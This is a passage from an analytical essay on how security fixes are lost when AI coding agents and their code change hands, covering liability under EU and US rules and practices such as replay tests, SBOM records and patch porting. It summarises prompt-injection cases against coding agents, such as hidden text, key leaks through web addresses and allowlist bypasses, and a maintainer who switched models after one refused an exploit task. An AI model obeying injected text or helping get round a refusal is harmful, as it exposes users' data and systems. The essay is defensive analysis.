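The 35-point gap may not hold in ordinary projects, because the researchers picked tasks that had similar code nearby and made that code consistently secure or insecure, while most real projects are mixed. They also studied single tasks, so their suggestion that flaws will multiply as agents copy from one another is still a prediction. But the results suggest that a partial fix is riskier than it seems. If a team repairs a flaw in one place and leaves the same pattern in five others, an agent that later rewrites the repaired part has five bad examples to follow, whereas repairing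 all six would give it good ones.

### What teams lose when people leave

Research on ordinary software teams supports the idea that departures damage a product. *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software Defects* (Mockus, 2010) studied a large commercial project and found that customers were more likely to report defects in code close to a recent change in the organisation. Recent departures were also associated with more defects.

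In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, Rigby, Zhu and colleagues (2016) studied Google's Chrome browser and a project at the telecoms company Avaya. They counted files as abandoned when the developers who knew them had left. Losses varied widely, and a project could lose more than three times as much knowledge in a bad period as in an average one. The researchers correctly predicted who would take over a departing developer's files only 34% to 48% of the time. A company that relies on the right colleague to remember an old flaw is therefore taking a considerable risk, especially when several senior people leave at once, as in Google's deal with Windsurf.

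Neither study measured whether fixed security flaws come back. Trouble in a project may also cause both the departures and the defects. No public evidence suggests that turnover explains the return of Claude Code's flaw. The people who fixed it in 2025 may still have been at Anthropic when it returned, working on something else.

### Mistakes that need no forgetting

The flaw may sometimes return because developers make the same mistake independently. Checking a project's Git status is the obvious way to find out what has changed, and few programmers would expect it to run a stranger's program. The mistake is so natural that it will keep appearing in new products, regardless of what their makers remember. Researchers also keep finding the flaw independently. Steven learned in 2022 that two people at Sonar had submitted similar work to Git's developers, and in 2026 the makers closed five of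 Manifold's eight reports as duplicates.

This objection is strong for most of the seven agents. Codex, goose, Grok Build, Hermes Agent and Qwen Code have no known earlier fix that their makers could have lost. The makers could have learned from Microsoft's 2021 fix or from Steven's advisory, but only by studying other companies' old flaws before writing a routine feature, and few teams have time to do that for every feature.

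The argument that the mistake was independent is much weaker for Claude Code. The programmer who brought the startup flaw back may never have heard of it, so the mistake may have been independent in that sense. But Anthropic had already fixed the flaw once and knew how to detect it. A test for it would have failed in June 2026 whether the programmer had deleted the old fix or made a new mistake.

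## Who is responsible for a known flaw after the code changes hands

Only Anthropic could be responsible for the flaw that returned to Claude Code, but when code passes between companies, each can blame another. A fork's developers can blame the upstream developers for writing the flaw. The upstream developers can reply that they never promised the fork anything, and both can point out that they warned their users. A simple solution, which European law largely adopts, is to hold whoever ships a product responsible for its known flaws, no matter who wrote them.

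A maker responsible for a known flaw can patch it, switch off the faulty feature or, if neither is practical, describe the flaw clearly enough for users to protect themselves. The maker is at fault if it does none of these.

### The case for holding the shipper responsible

The argument has three premises:

1. Whoever ships a product controls what its users run.
2. The shipper can find out what people already know about the code.
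3. Someone who controls a danger and can find out about it has a duty to deal with it.

Cursor's outdated browser engine fits the argument well. Chromium's developers had published the flaws and the fixes, and Cursor's maker could have found them by looking up one version number. Neither Chromium's developers nor Microsoft could install an update on a Cursor user's machine. If Cursor's maker had no duty to act, nobody did, which seems wrong because it could have protected all Cursor users by releasing an update.

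Private reports are a problem for the premise about what a company can find out. In July 2025, Google could not have looked up what Rehberger had told Windsurf privately in May, but it could have asked, and a company making a deal of that size is in a good position to insist on an answer. "Can find out" should therefore include what a company could learn by asking during the deal, though it can't reasonably include a report that the seller hides or has lost.

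A fork's developers usually have no seller to ask, so they depend on public information, and most have to check each upstream flaw by hand. A company with paying customers can afford to have someone read upstream's advisories every week, but this is a burden for one person with a hobby project.

Control of the code and knowledge of a flaw create a duty even for volunteers, but a much smaller one. Most of the maintainers who confirmed a flaw to Lefeuvre and colleagues said they lacked the people to deal with it. A volunteer who gives software away has not promised anybody a patch and may stop at any time. But it takes only a few minutes to add a notice that the project is no longer maintained.

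**"As is" licences** disclaim open-source authors' responsibility to people who copy their code, but they don't settle what those people owe their own customers. Microsoft publishes VS Code's source under the MIT licence, which offers the software "as is", without any warranty. Cursor is built on that code, so its maker can't demand a patch from Microsoft, but it may still owe one to its customers. The disclaimer arguably strengthens the customers' claim on Cursor's maker, since they have none on Microsoft. The Apache licence, which Cline and Roo Code use, lets anyone who redistributes the code offer a warranty, but only on their own behalf.

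A company that ships an agent has the least control over flaws in someone else's model. Cursor's maker can't retrain Claude, but it chooses which models to offer and writes the harness that limits what a misled model can do, so it is responsible for containing the damage. For example, a company that builds on Gemini can't stop the model from obeying invisible text, but its harness could remove invisible characters before the model reads a file. Google has less of an excuse with Antigravity because it makes both the model and the harness.

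### Who else could be responsible

Some people would give upstream developers the main responsibility, because they often learn of a flaw first and know which commit fixes it. Phone makers often lacked that knowledge, which helped to delay Android fixes. One notice from upstream could save hundreds of teams from each having to search for the fix.

Those teams are hard to find. A project can have hundreds of forks, most of them probably unused, and a private warning to that many strangers would soon leak. Edera needed two months to coordinate only a handful of related projects. A more workable duty is for upstream to publish each security fix and identify the exact commit, perhaps with advance notice to a few large forks. This helps the shipper, but somebody at the fork must still read the notice and apply the fix.

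Another view is that the seller should have to disclose known flaws. Only the seller knows about the private reports, and listing them takes very little work. Without a duty to disclose, the seller has a reason to keep quiet because it wants a high price, and the buyer has a reason not to ask because it can later say it did not know.

Disclosing flaws before a sale is complete can be risky. If Windsurf had given OpenAI a list of its unfixed flaws before their deal fell through, a competitor would have had instructions for attacking Windsurf's users. A seller could instead reveal the number and severity of open reports during the talks, and the details once the sale is complete. I think the case for a duty to disclose is very strong, but the duty applies only to sales and licences, because an open-source fork has no seller.

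A third view is that users accept the risk. Coding agents are useful because they act without constant supervision, and prompt injection has no complete fix, so anyone who uses one takes a risk. Many users are professional programmers who can judge that risk for themselves, and a maker that removed every risky feature would take that choice away from them.

This argument works when the warning is specific and users can act on it. Willison recommends that any keys a coding agent can see should belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little. Users who know that an agent can leak passwords through web addresses have a reason to follow this advice, but those who have read only a general security warning may not see the need. Users must also have an alternative. With Windsurf's unapproved MCP tools, even a well-informed user could only disable the tool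 or stop using the product.

The argument also assumes that the people who accept the risk are the ones who bear it. If an agent leaks a company's customer records, the leak harms customers who never saw the warning.

### "Known issue", "informative" and "not a security boundary"

Makers often answer flaw reports with stock phrases. Many of these come from bug bounty programmes, where the immediate question is whether to pay the researcher. But people read them as statements about whether the product has a flaw, and makers sometimes use them that way too.

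A maker can reasonably answer a report with "known issue" to avoid paying for the same discovery twice. But this doesn't answer a complaint that the product is unsafe, because the maker is acknowledging that it knows about the flaw. The reply is sound if the maker listed the problem before the report arrived, the entry covers it, and somebody is working on a fix. Google's list for Antigravity met some of these conditions, but Google widened one entry after Mindgard had reported the flaw.

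On HackerOne, "informative" means that a report contains useful information but doesn't call for action. That label is reasonable when the attack gives the attacker no new abilities, for instance because the attacker must already have full control of the victim's computer. The label is less convincing for the Git flaw in Grok Build, since OpenAI published CVEs for the same kind of flaw in Codex. Both companies could be right only if some difference between the products made the flaw harmless in Grok Build, and nobody has published evidence of such a difference.

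"Not a security boundary" means the maker never promised the protection would hold against a determined attacker. Cursor is right to say roughly this about its allowlist, and Rehberger is right to say it about a model's refusals.

A maker who replies that a protection is not a security boundary should be able to name one that is. The reply is sound if a sandbox stops the harmful command after the allowlist has failed. If nothing else stops the command, the maker has only explained why the attack works. The reply is also weak when the product encourages people to rely on the protection, as an allowlist does by offering to run approved commands without asking.

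A vendor's reply that a behaviour is "intended" does not show that the behaviour is safe. Windsurf's agent was designed to fetch web pages without asking, and that design was the flaw. A vendor that calls a report "out of scope" may mean only that it will not pay a bounty for it. Cursor gave Mindgard that answer in 2026 and later fixed the flaw anyway.

A buyer who asks for all open security reports won't see the ones the seller closed as "informative" or "intended". Buyers should therefore ask for closed reports too, at least those in which the researcher demonstrated an attack.

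### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU, wherever the maker is based. The duty to report attacks has applied since 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The European Commission confirmed both dates in July 2026 in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The guidance is not binding, but cyberresilienceact.eu expects the authorities that enforce the Act to use it as their reference point (*On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026).

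The Act covers software that users install, such as an agent in an editor or terminal. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), it usually does not cover software that runs only on the maker's servers, so an agent that people use only through a website is usually outside it. Servers count as part of an installed product if the manufacturer is responsible for their software and the product needs them to perform one of its functions. By that definition, Gemini is probably part of Antigravity, but another company's model is probably not part of Cursor. This roughly matches the argument from control.

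The European Parliament and Council define a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name or trademark, even if the product is free. A company that sells a renamed fork is therefore responsible for the whole product, including code it never changed.

Someone who keeps the old name can also become a manufacturer by making a "substantial modification" and supplying the result commercially. A modification is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or changes its intended purpose. The modifier is responsible for the affected part, or for the entire product if the change affects the whole product's security. A patch that only reduces risk doesn't normally count, so applying upstream's fixes shouldn't create new duties. The Cybersecurity Coalition (2026), which had raised concerns about the draft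 guidance, welcomed the final version partly because it made heavy paperwork for routine fixes less likely.

The duties cover some kinds of loss better than others:

| Kind of loss | What a manufacturer must do from December 2027 |
|---|---|
| Missed or delayed fix | Include available security patches at launch, then handle flaws in the product and its components throughout the support period |
| Safeguard left behind | Assess the risks of the product as people will actually use it, though without a specific duty to replace upstream's safeguards |
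| Undone fix | Test the product regularly and update the tests as new threats appear |
| Lost report | Keep a record of known flaws, including information from outsiders, though without a specific duty to give it to a buyer |

The support period must be at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. An annex to the Act also requires products to have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. "Exploitable" means an attacker could use the flaw effectively in practice. Cursor's maker could therefore argue that an old browser flaw is harmless in an editor, but it would need a documented risk assessment to support the claim.

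Under the Act, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell whoever maintains the component, fix the flaw in its own product and share any fix it has written. It doesn't have to persuade the maintainer to accept the fix, according to Commission text that Huehn quotes in *Answers to questions about upstreaming patches*. This duty could help when a fork has a fix that the original project lacks, a problem Zhu and colleagues found. The Act doesn't require the original project to find its forks and warn them about flaws.

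It is also unclear whether a fork's original project counts as a component, which the Act defines as software intended for integration into a larger system. Chromium fits that definition well, but VS Code fits it less well because it is a finished product that Cursor's developers copied and changed.

**The reporting duty already in force is narrow.** A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. Severe security incidents have a similar timetable. These duties apply to products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026), so they cover the current coding agents.

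But Rehberger's findings in Antigravity would not have triggered the duty unless somebody malicious had also used them, because a researcher's demonstration does not count as an attack. Flaws in old browser engines are harder to classify. Attackers had already used some of the Chromium flaws that OX found in Cursor and Windsurf, though not necessarily against those editors. The Act's definition requires reliable evidence that somebody has exploited the flaw "in a system", and does not say that the system must run the manufacturer's own product. Read literally, the definition could require a fork's maker to report an unpatched Chromium flaw that attackers have used only against Chrome. A maker would probably object that nobody had attacked its users.

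The time limits start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation. The Commission interprets this as the point when an initial assessment has given the manufacturer a reasonable degree of certainty. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the reporting platform does not record this moment for exploited flaws, so manufacturers need to keep their own records. A company that does not read its security mailbox might argue that the time limits never started.

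**Open-source projects have lighter duties or none.** People who contribute code without controlling releases are not responsible for the product. An organisation that gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use but doesn't sell it can be an "open-source software steward". It must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws to the extent that it is involved in development. Authorities can't fine stewards under the Act.

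The Open Source Security Foundation warned that 66% of open source practitioners were unaware of the Cyber Resilience Act deadline and unready for it (Muncaster, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*).

Under the full rules, a company that closes a commercial product but stays in business must still handle the product's flaws until the support period ends. A manufacturer that ceases operations and so can't meet its duties must tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users beforehand. Roo Code's makers shut it down about 19 months before those rules begin and carried on with another product.

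### Compensation and the EU AI Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets obligations for manufacturers, while the new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until the same date to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

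The directive covers software. DataGuidance explains that a company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on a product counts as one. A product that is substantially modified by an update counts as newly supplied, so an old agent product could come under the new rules. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a security update, and writing "as is" into its terms doesn't remove that liability.

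The directive's limits matter more for coding agents, because only individuals can claim and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for work and to data used for professional purposes. A leak of private information is not enough by itself to support a claim. Somebody whose agent destroyed their family photos might have a claim, while a company whose source code leaked would have to rely on its contract or on other law. The directive also exempts free software supplied outside any commercial activity.

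Article 25 of the EU's AI Act resembles these rules. A company takes on the duties of a "provider" if it puts its name on a high-risk AI system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Few coding agents are affected, because the high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, but not writing software.

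A company that turned a general agent into a tool for screening job applicants would be covered. The original provider would have to give the new provider the information and technical help it needed, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out such a use. Neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor the Product Liability Directive has such a direct duty to pass knowledge to the next maker. Such a duty would be valuable for ordinary coding agents too.

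### American practice

The United States has no general federal law like the Cyber Resilience Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices, but it must show that a practice causes substantial harm, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the harm, and that no benefit outweighs it. Asking whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the harm is close to asking whether they really accepted the risk.

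Three FTC actions are relevant to inherited code. In 2013 the phone maker HTC settled charges that it had weakened a working protection in Android when it modified the code, as a fork's developers might. Android makes apps get the user's permission before using features such as the microphone, and HTC's changes allegedly let apps bypass this requirement. The FTC also alleged that HTC had no process for handling security reports from outsiders. HTC agreed to release patches.

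In January 2022 the FTC warned companies that it could take action if they failed to protect consumers' data from a known flaw in Log4j, a free software component used in a huge number of products. Volunteers maintained Log4j, but the FTC aimed its warning at the companies using it.

The third action concerned Marriott's purchase of Starwood. In October 2024 the FTC announced a settlement with both companies over a series of data breaches, including one that began before the sale. The FTC alleged, among other failings, that outdated software had not been patched. The settlement required a new security programme. The FTC treated Marriott as responsible for Starwood's systems once it had taken control of them.

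These examples give limited support to the view that the current owner is responsible. Two were settlements and one was a warning, so no court ruled on the principle. None involved a coding agent. The FTC also chooses its cases, so a maker can't assume a practice is lawful just because the FTC hasn't acted against it.

### A volunteer fork

Suppose a programmer forks Roo Code, renames it and gives it away. The fork has the allowlist flaws that became public after Roo Code closed, and the programmer has no time to fix them.

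If the programmer makes no money from the fork, the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply. According to Orrick, a donation link doesn't change this unless the donation is in effect the price of the software or some of its functions. The Product Liability Directive doesn't apply either. A foundation that took over the fork could become a steward, which has lighter duties.

Under the argument from control, the programmer should still disclose that the flaws are unfixed and turn off automatic approval if that is easy, though the law requires neither step. Users who want more than this should choose a product whose maker has promised support.

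From December 2027, a company that builds the fork into a commercial product must check the code it uses, handle the flaws and send the programmer any fix it writes. The programmer would not become responsible for the company's product.

### A company selling a renamed fork

Suppose a company forks VS Code, adds an agent and sells subscriptions in Europe. VS Code's maintainers fix a flaw in March 2028, but the company still has not added the fix to its fork by September.

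The company is the manufacturer because it markets the product under its own name. It can't defend itself by saying that Microsoft wrote the flaw or that Microsoft's licence disclaims all warranties. It might have a defence if it had shown that attackers couldn't use the flaw in its product, or had fixed the flaw with different code. Otherwise, a six-month delay would be hard to reconcile with its duty to handle flaws effectively. Missing the fix in 2026 probably wouldn't break these European security rules, because the main duties have not started.

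A company that leaves a setting like Cursor's workspace trust off by default would also need a better defence than having documented the choice. Documentation helps users who read it, but the Act requires a secure default. The company could argue that its risk assessment justified the default, but the authorities could disagree.

The company would not have to keep patching every old version. If it has released a substantially modified new version, it may fix flaws only in that version, provided that existing users can move to it free of charge and without paying to change their computers or other software. This exception might matter for products like Kilo's older 5.x line, which was built on Roo Code.

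### A licensee of closed code

Finally, suppose a large company licenses another company's private code and releases an agent under its own name, as Google did with Antigravity. Researchers had already reported a data leak to the original maker, which has not fixed it.

The licensee is the manufacturer of its own product and must check the code it takes in. Of the three, it has the least public information, since nobody outside the original maker can inspect the code's history. But it has the most bargaining power. Unlike a small volunteer project, it can refuse to sign until it has seen the reports of unfixed flaws and can test the code before release.

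If the licensed code counts as a component, the licensee would also have to report flaws to the original maker. After 2027, this might oblige Google to tell Cognition about flaws in Antigravity code that came from Windsurf. That would be useful because the two companies compete for the same customers and otherwise have little reason to help each other.

The original maker might have duties to the licensee too, since the Act also covers components sold separately. The parties could easily disagree about whether a one-time copy of source code qualifies and how long the original maker would have to support it, so they would do better to settle this in the contract. The contract could require a list of every security report at signing, including closed ones, and require each company to forward later reports that might affect the other's copy.

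## Practices and standards that could keep fixes in place

A company that accepts responsibility for its product's known flaws still has to find them, fix them and notice if a fix stops working. Seven practices could help, though none covers all five kinds of loss. The evidence for them is uneven. Researchers have measured automated patch porting in detail, but nobody seems to have studied whether security handovers work.

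### Tests that replay old attacks

When a team fixes a flaw, it can turn a researcher's demonstration of it into a harmless automated test that tries the attack on every new version. If the flaw returns, the test fails and the team finds out before its users do. The test sits in the same repository as the code, so anyone who forks the project gets it. A fork's team can also fetch the tests that upstream adds later and run them on its own product. A failure suggests that the fork is missing a fix, even if nobody on the team has read upstream's patch.

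A test that passes when a harmful command doesn't run will also pass if the product crashes before reaching that command. *Beyond the Patch* (Garware, 2026) addresses this by pairing every attack with a permitted action that must succeed in the same run. If the permitted action fails, the result counts as inconclusive rather than as a pass. This adds one check per test, which seems well worth it.

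A test can also cover too little if it only replays the reported attack, because the same flaw may remain elsewhere in the code. Garware's main example is PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building agents. An attacker who could plant a file in PraisonAI's working folder could get the framework to run it. The developers addressed this flaw (CVE-2026-40287) by requiring the operator's permission in two places where the framework loaded such files, but they missed a third. Garware tested version 4.6.31 and found that the reported attack failed but an attack through the third place still worked. The remaining flaw got its own CVE number and was fixed in version 4.6.32.

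That is a single case, and Garware's other five examples only compare versions before and after a fix, so the study can't show how common such gaps are. It does suggest that whoever writes the test should read the patch and look for other ways to get the same result.

A fix may also cover only some of a product's modes. In Langroid, another framework, two early fixes hardened the default mode of a tool that evaluates expressions. A later advisory also treated similar behaviour in the tool's optional trusted mode as a flaw. Coding agents have several approval modes, so their makers need to run each test in every mode where the protection should hold.

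### How often to repeat a prompt injection test

An injection may fail nine times and succeed the tenth, so one passing test is weak evidence that a fix still works. Suppose a fix reduced an attack's success rate to 2%, and a later change of model raised it to 10%. A single run would still pass 90% of the time. The chance that *n* runs all pass is 0.9 to the power of *n*, which first drops below 5% at 29 runs.

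Requiring 29 clean runs creates a different problem. Even if the fix still works as well as it ever did, at least one of the 29 attacks will succeed 44% of the time, and the team will soon learn to ignore the alarm. It is better to run the test more often and tolerate a few successes:

| Rule for passing | Chance of passing at a 2% success rate | Chance of passing at a 10% success rate |
|---|---|---|
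| 1 run, and the attack fails | 98% | 90% |
| 29 runs, and all the attacks fail | 56% | 5% |
| 100 runs, and at most 5 attacks succeed | 98% | 6% |

The last rule separates the two cases well, but a product with 50 such tests would need 5,000 agent runs per release. The calculation also assumes the runs are independent and use the same attack. A real attacker can try different wordings, so the tests can detect whether a known attack has become more effective, but they don't measure how safe the product is.

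Many tests don't need a model. To check whether a product asks before fetching a web page, a programmer can replace the model with a short script that always requests the page and see whether the approval prompt appears. The harness should behave the same way every time, so one run is normally enough, and the result still applies if the model changes. Teams should write tests this way whenever the protection is in the harness.

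Replay tests are weakest for protections outside the repository. A test for a filter that runs on upstream's servers would fail in a fork, showing that the fork lacks the filter. But upstream probably keeps that test with its server code, which the fork's team can't access.

### One checkpoint, on by default

PraisonAI's developers missed one of the places that loaded files because they had to add the permission check to each one separately. If every loader had gone through one shared function, a single check would have covered them all. VS Code's gate in front of Git works on the same principle.

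A safety check should run immediately before the action, after the program has finished interpreting the input. CrewAI's developers used this order when they repaired a tool that could write files outside its permitted folder. The repaired tool works out the final location first and refuses to write if it is outside the folder. According to the advisory reproduced by CIRCL (2026), the OCaml web library cohttp cleaned up a requested file path before decoding special characters in it, so a harmless-looking path could turn into one that led outside the website's folder. Roo Code's allowlist check had a similar weakness because it judged a command's text before the shell interpreted it.

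A checkpoint does little for users if it is off by default, as workspace trust is in Cursor. Turning it on can tire users with more approval requests, but checks that need no response from the user, such as CrewAI's, avoid this problem.

If a protection is in only one place, one mistake can disable it everywhere, and a fork's developers can lose it entirely by replacing the part of the program that contains it. Google may have lost VS Code's protection for the settings folder this way when it put a different agent in Antigravity. Protections for files and commands are therefore safer in the functions that open files and start programs than in the agent, because a new agent will probably still call those functions.

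### Recording where the code came from

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. An ordinary SBOM for Cursor would include Electron, which Cursor contains, but might not mention VS Code, which Cursor was forked from.

CycloneDX, a widely used SBOM format, has fields for this. According to CycloneDX's *Pedigree*, a component's record can list its ancestors, the commits and patches that its developers applied, and the flaws that each patch resolves. Here is a shortened record for Wren, the invented fork of Heron:

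```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [{
    "type": "application",
    "bom-ref": "wren",
    "name": "wren",
    "version": "2.4.0",
    "pedigree": {
      "ancestors": [
        {"type": "application", "name": "heron", "version": "1.8.0"}
      ],
      "patches": [{
        "type": "backport",
        "diff": {"url": "patches/heron-1.diff"},
        "resolves": [{"type": "security", "id": "HERON-1"}]
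      }]
    }
  }],
  "vulnerabilities": [
    {"id": "HERON-1",
     "analysis": {"state": "resolved_with_pedigree"},
     "affects": [{"ref": "wren"}]},
    {"id": "HERON-2",
     "analysis": {"state": "not_affected",
                  "justification": "code_not_present"},
     "affects": [{"ref": "wren"}]}
  ]
}
```

The record shows that Wren came from Heron 1.8.0 and that its developers have ported the fix for HERON-1. They have also decided that HERON-2 doesn't affect Wren, because Wren no longer contains the faulty code. A scanner could look up every flaw published for Heron since version 1.8.0, remove these two, and list the rest as possible missed fixes.

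The last part of the record is a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which records whether a known flaw affects a particular product. The status is generally affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. CycloneDX also lets a maker record that a flaw is exploitable and will not be fixed, which is a convenient way to document an accepted risk. When OX counted 94 browser flaws in Cursor, Cursor's maker could have used VEX statements to explain, flaw by flaw, which ones it thought were harmless, and outsiders could have checked the reasons.

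SPDX, the other main SBOM format, expresses the same facts as relationships between items. It can record that one package is a descendant or variant of another, or that a patch applies to it. CycloneDX also has a "variants" field. According to documentation on MetaCPAN, a catalogue of Perl software, this field is for two components that have nearly identical code when nobody knows which came from the other. Syntx and Cline might be such a case.

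The formats are ready, but the records' accuracy depends on the people who fill them in. Garware found errors in much simpler data. PraisonAI's advisories imply that version 4.5.139 contained the first fix, but the published package didn't have it until 4.5.140. For a flaw in CrewAI, the maintainers of other databases had guessed that any release after 1.10.2rc1 was safe, but Garware showed that 1.11.0 was not. A VEX statement based on either source would have been wrong.

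These formats also describe code much better than behaviour. A changed default or a missing server filter can be recorded in a free-text note, but scanners can't easily compare that kind of text. A company that sells a closed fork may not want to publish the fork's ancestry, though a large customer could ask for the record as a condition of buying.

### Databases that follow shared history

Lefeuvre and colleagues' method finds inherited flaws without relying on anyone's declaration. It treats two repositories as related if they share a commit, which catches copies on different hosting sites and copies uploaded without GitHub's fork button. The method also works with existing OSV records, because it applies OSV's rules to the combined history of all the related projects. OSV could therefore adopt it without asking anyone to rewrite old advisories.

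Maintainers would get more false alarms, since about three in ten of the audited alarms were wrong. The database would still not cover closed forks or pasted copies, so a company with a closed fork would have to run the method itself, and it could do so only if it had kept the original commits.

Zhu and colleagues built a monitoring service that suggests which changes a project should take. From half a million commits made in forks, it picked out 12,284 cases where a commit looked useful to a particular project and easy to apply there. The service can propose these changes to the project automatically. Well-chosen proposals have a good chance of being accepted, since the original projects accepted about 90% of the changes that forks offered them. However, people presumably offered their best work, so automated proposals might be accepted less often.

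Vulnerability databases depend on records that are taking longer to arrive. Willison (2026) quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone. The project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in one recent month, most of them with some substance. GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks, so Craig-Wood releases fixes marked "CVE-PENDING". A team maintaining a fork will start weeks late if it waits for the number before acting.

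### Porting patches automatically

Once a missing fix is identified, someone still has to add it to the product. If the fork's code has changed since the split, they have to port the patch, which means adapting it to the current code. *Mitigating Implicit Inconsistencies in Patch Porting* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 20.5% of patches need porting across forked projects.

Language models can do part of this work. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting*, collected 1,234 real cases in C and C++ and compared five tools. The best was PortGPT, an agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to search the target code and revise the patch. On the 634 newest cases, its success depended heavily on how much the patch had to change:

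| Adaptation needed | Cases | PortGPT's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 162 | 85.2% |
| A different place in the code | 297 | 74.4% |
| New names or similar small edits | 79 | 49.4% |
| Different logic or structure | 96 | 24.0% |

PortGPT succeeded in 62.7% of the 118 cases that crossed from one repository to another, the situation closest to a fork. It took about two minutes and $0.38 per case. Reviewers counted a result as a success if it matched the human developers' patch closely enough. For 45 cases, Yang and colleagues could also test the result by running the patched program. PortGPT scored 80% on these cases in both review and testing, but the two methods disagreed about two of them, so a patch that passes review still needs to be tested.

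*BackportBench* (Zhong, Huang and He, 2025) uses tests to judge whether patches have been backported correctly, across 202 tasks from Python, Java and JavaScript packages. The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, solved 70.8% overall, including 91.1% of the Python tasks but only 43.5% of the JavaScript ones. The JavaScript result is more relevant to forks of VS Code, which is written mostly in TypeScript, a close relative of JavaScript, but it comes from just 23 tasks. A simpler method that received the right files in advance solved 14 of the 23, four more than the agent, which suggests that finding where the patch belongs is a large part of the difficulty.

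Claude Sonnet 4 failed on 31% of the *BackportBench* patches that needed no adaptation, and PortGPT failed on 15% of such patches in the other benchmark. Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and the agents available in late 2026 would probably do considerably better, but Git can copy most of these patches without a model. Of the 619 human-made ports that Zhong and colleagues examined, 48% needed no change and another 26% needed only a new location. Developers may have skipped the hard patches, so the true share of easy ones is probably lower. A fork's team should let Git try first and give an agent only what Git can't apply. The team can then run upstream's replay test on the result and have a person review it.

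The review matters because coding agents tend to imitate flawed code around them, as Sun and colleagues found. It also protects against malicious changes. In September 2026 Willison recommended waiting a few days before installing new versions of open-source packages, so that others have time to notice any tampering. A fork loses this protection if it ports every change immediately, but waiting every time leaves known flaws open. It seems reasonable to port security fixes as soon as somebody has read them and let other changes wait.

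### Advance notice, and the case against publishing fixes

Upstream maintainers can privately warn the teams behind known forks before publishing a fix, so that everyone releases it at the same time. Of the seven practices, only this one can remove the delay completely. It is also more manageable than the total number of forks suggests. Zhu and colleagues found that popular projects with any active forks had an average of 3.9. Most had one or two, although one had 207.

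This work may still fall to volunteers. In 2018 the developer of git-annex, a file-management program, spent a week and a half working in secret on fixes for flaws that also affected other programs. In *two security holes and a new library*, joeyh (2018) recalls mostly disliking the secrecy but thinking it was right in this case.

Flaws may no longer stay secret long enough for a fixed version to be released. In October, InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) described the experience of Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of cohttp. Somebody reported a file path flaw in cohttp on 11 August 2026, and Madhavapeddy posted a fix for public review on 14 August, about a week before the fixed version came out. Madhavapeddy writes in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026) that probes for this type of flaw reached his own website within about ten minutes. He concluded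 that automated systems were watching public repositories for fixes.

The timing is suggestive but not proof, because attackers have scanned websites for this common type of flaw for decades and Madhavapeddy doesn't report how many such probes his site normally received. His other observation is harder to dismiss. Before the fix was public, he gave his own agent a rough description of the problem, and it found several related flaws and built a working attack in under a minute. He used DeepSeek V4 Pro because Claude Fable had refused the task.

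A serious objection to most of the measures above is that publishing fixes, tests and lists of affected versions helps attackers as well as fork teams, and attackers may be quicker. PentesterLab (2026) argues that defenders used to have some time after a patch became public, because working out the flaw took skill and hours of reading, and that AI has almost eliminated this effort. In an experiment that supports the point, Shehada and Qian gave AI agents public Linux fixes and got working attacks on Android for 17 of 152 flaws. A successful attack took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and $321, while the fixes took months to reach Google's Pixel phones.

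The objection is right about slow forks: their users are worse off on the day upstream publishes. But open-source developers can't deliver a fix without publishing the code, so the real choice is whether to label it. Leaving out the label mostly hurts defenders. An attacker's agent can read every new commit to find the few that matter, while a fork's team with no time to do the same will overlook an unlabelled fix. Only three of the 17 flaws that Shehada and Qian's agents exploited had appeared in Google's security bulletins for Android. (All of the flaws had CVE numbers, so they weren't completely unlabelled.)

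Attackers also often know about a flaw before a fix exists. Madhavapeddy cites an estimate that exploitation now begins on average seven days before the patch, compared with about 63 days after it in 2018 and 2019. The estimate presumably covers only exploited flaws, but for those, keeping the patch quiet would have protected few people.

AI also helps defenders. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) cites a benchmark in which leading agents were notably better at patching vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Porting a patch cost 38 cents, compared with $321 for developing an attack, although the two figures come from very different tasks. People are now the main bottleneck because, as Madhavapeddy points out, maintainers can't check and release fixes any faster than before.

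The best response is to shorten the period in which a fix is public but users can't yet install it. Upstream can prepare the patch privately, give active forks a few days' notice, and then publish the labelled fix and the finished release together. The drawback is that fewer people review a private patch. Madhavapeddy's fix was public for about a week without a release because he wanted more people to review it. Upstream can also share the replay test with the forks first and publish it a few weeks later, since an attacker may learn more from the test than from the patch. These steps don't help users of an abandoned fork such as tokio-tar, who need to find out that they should switch.

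### A security handover

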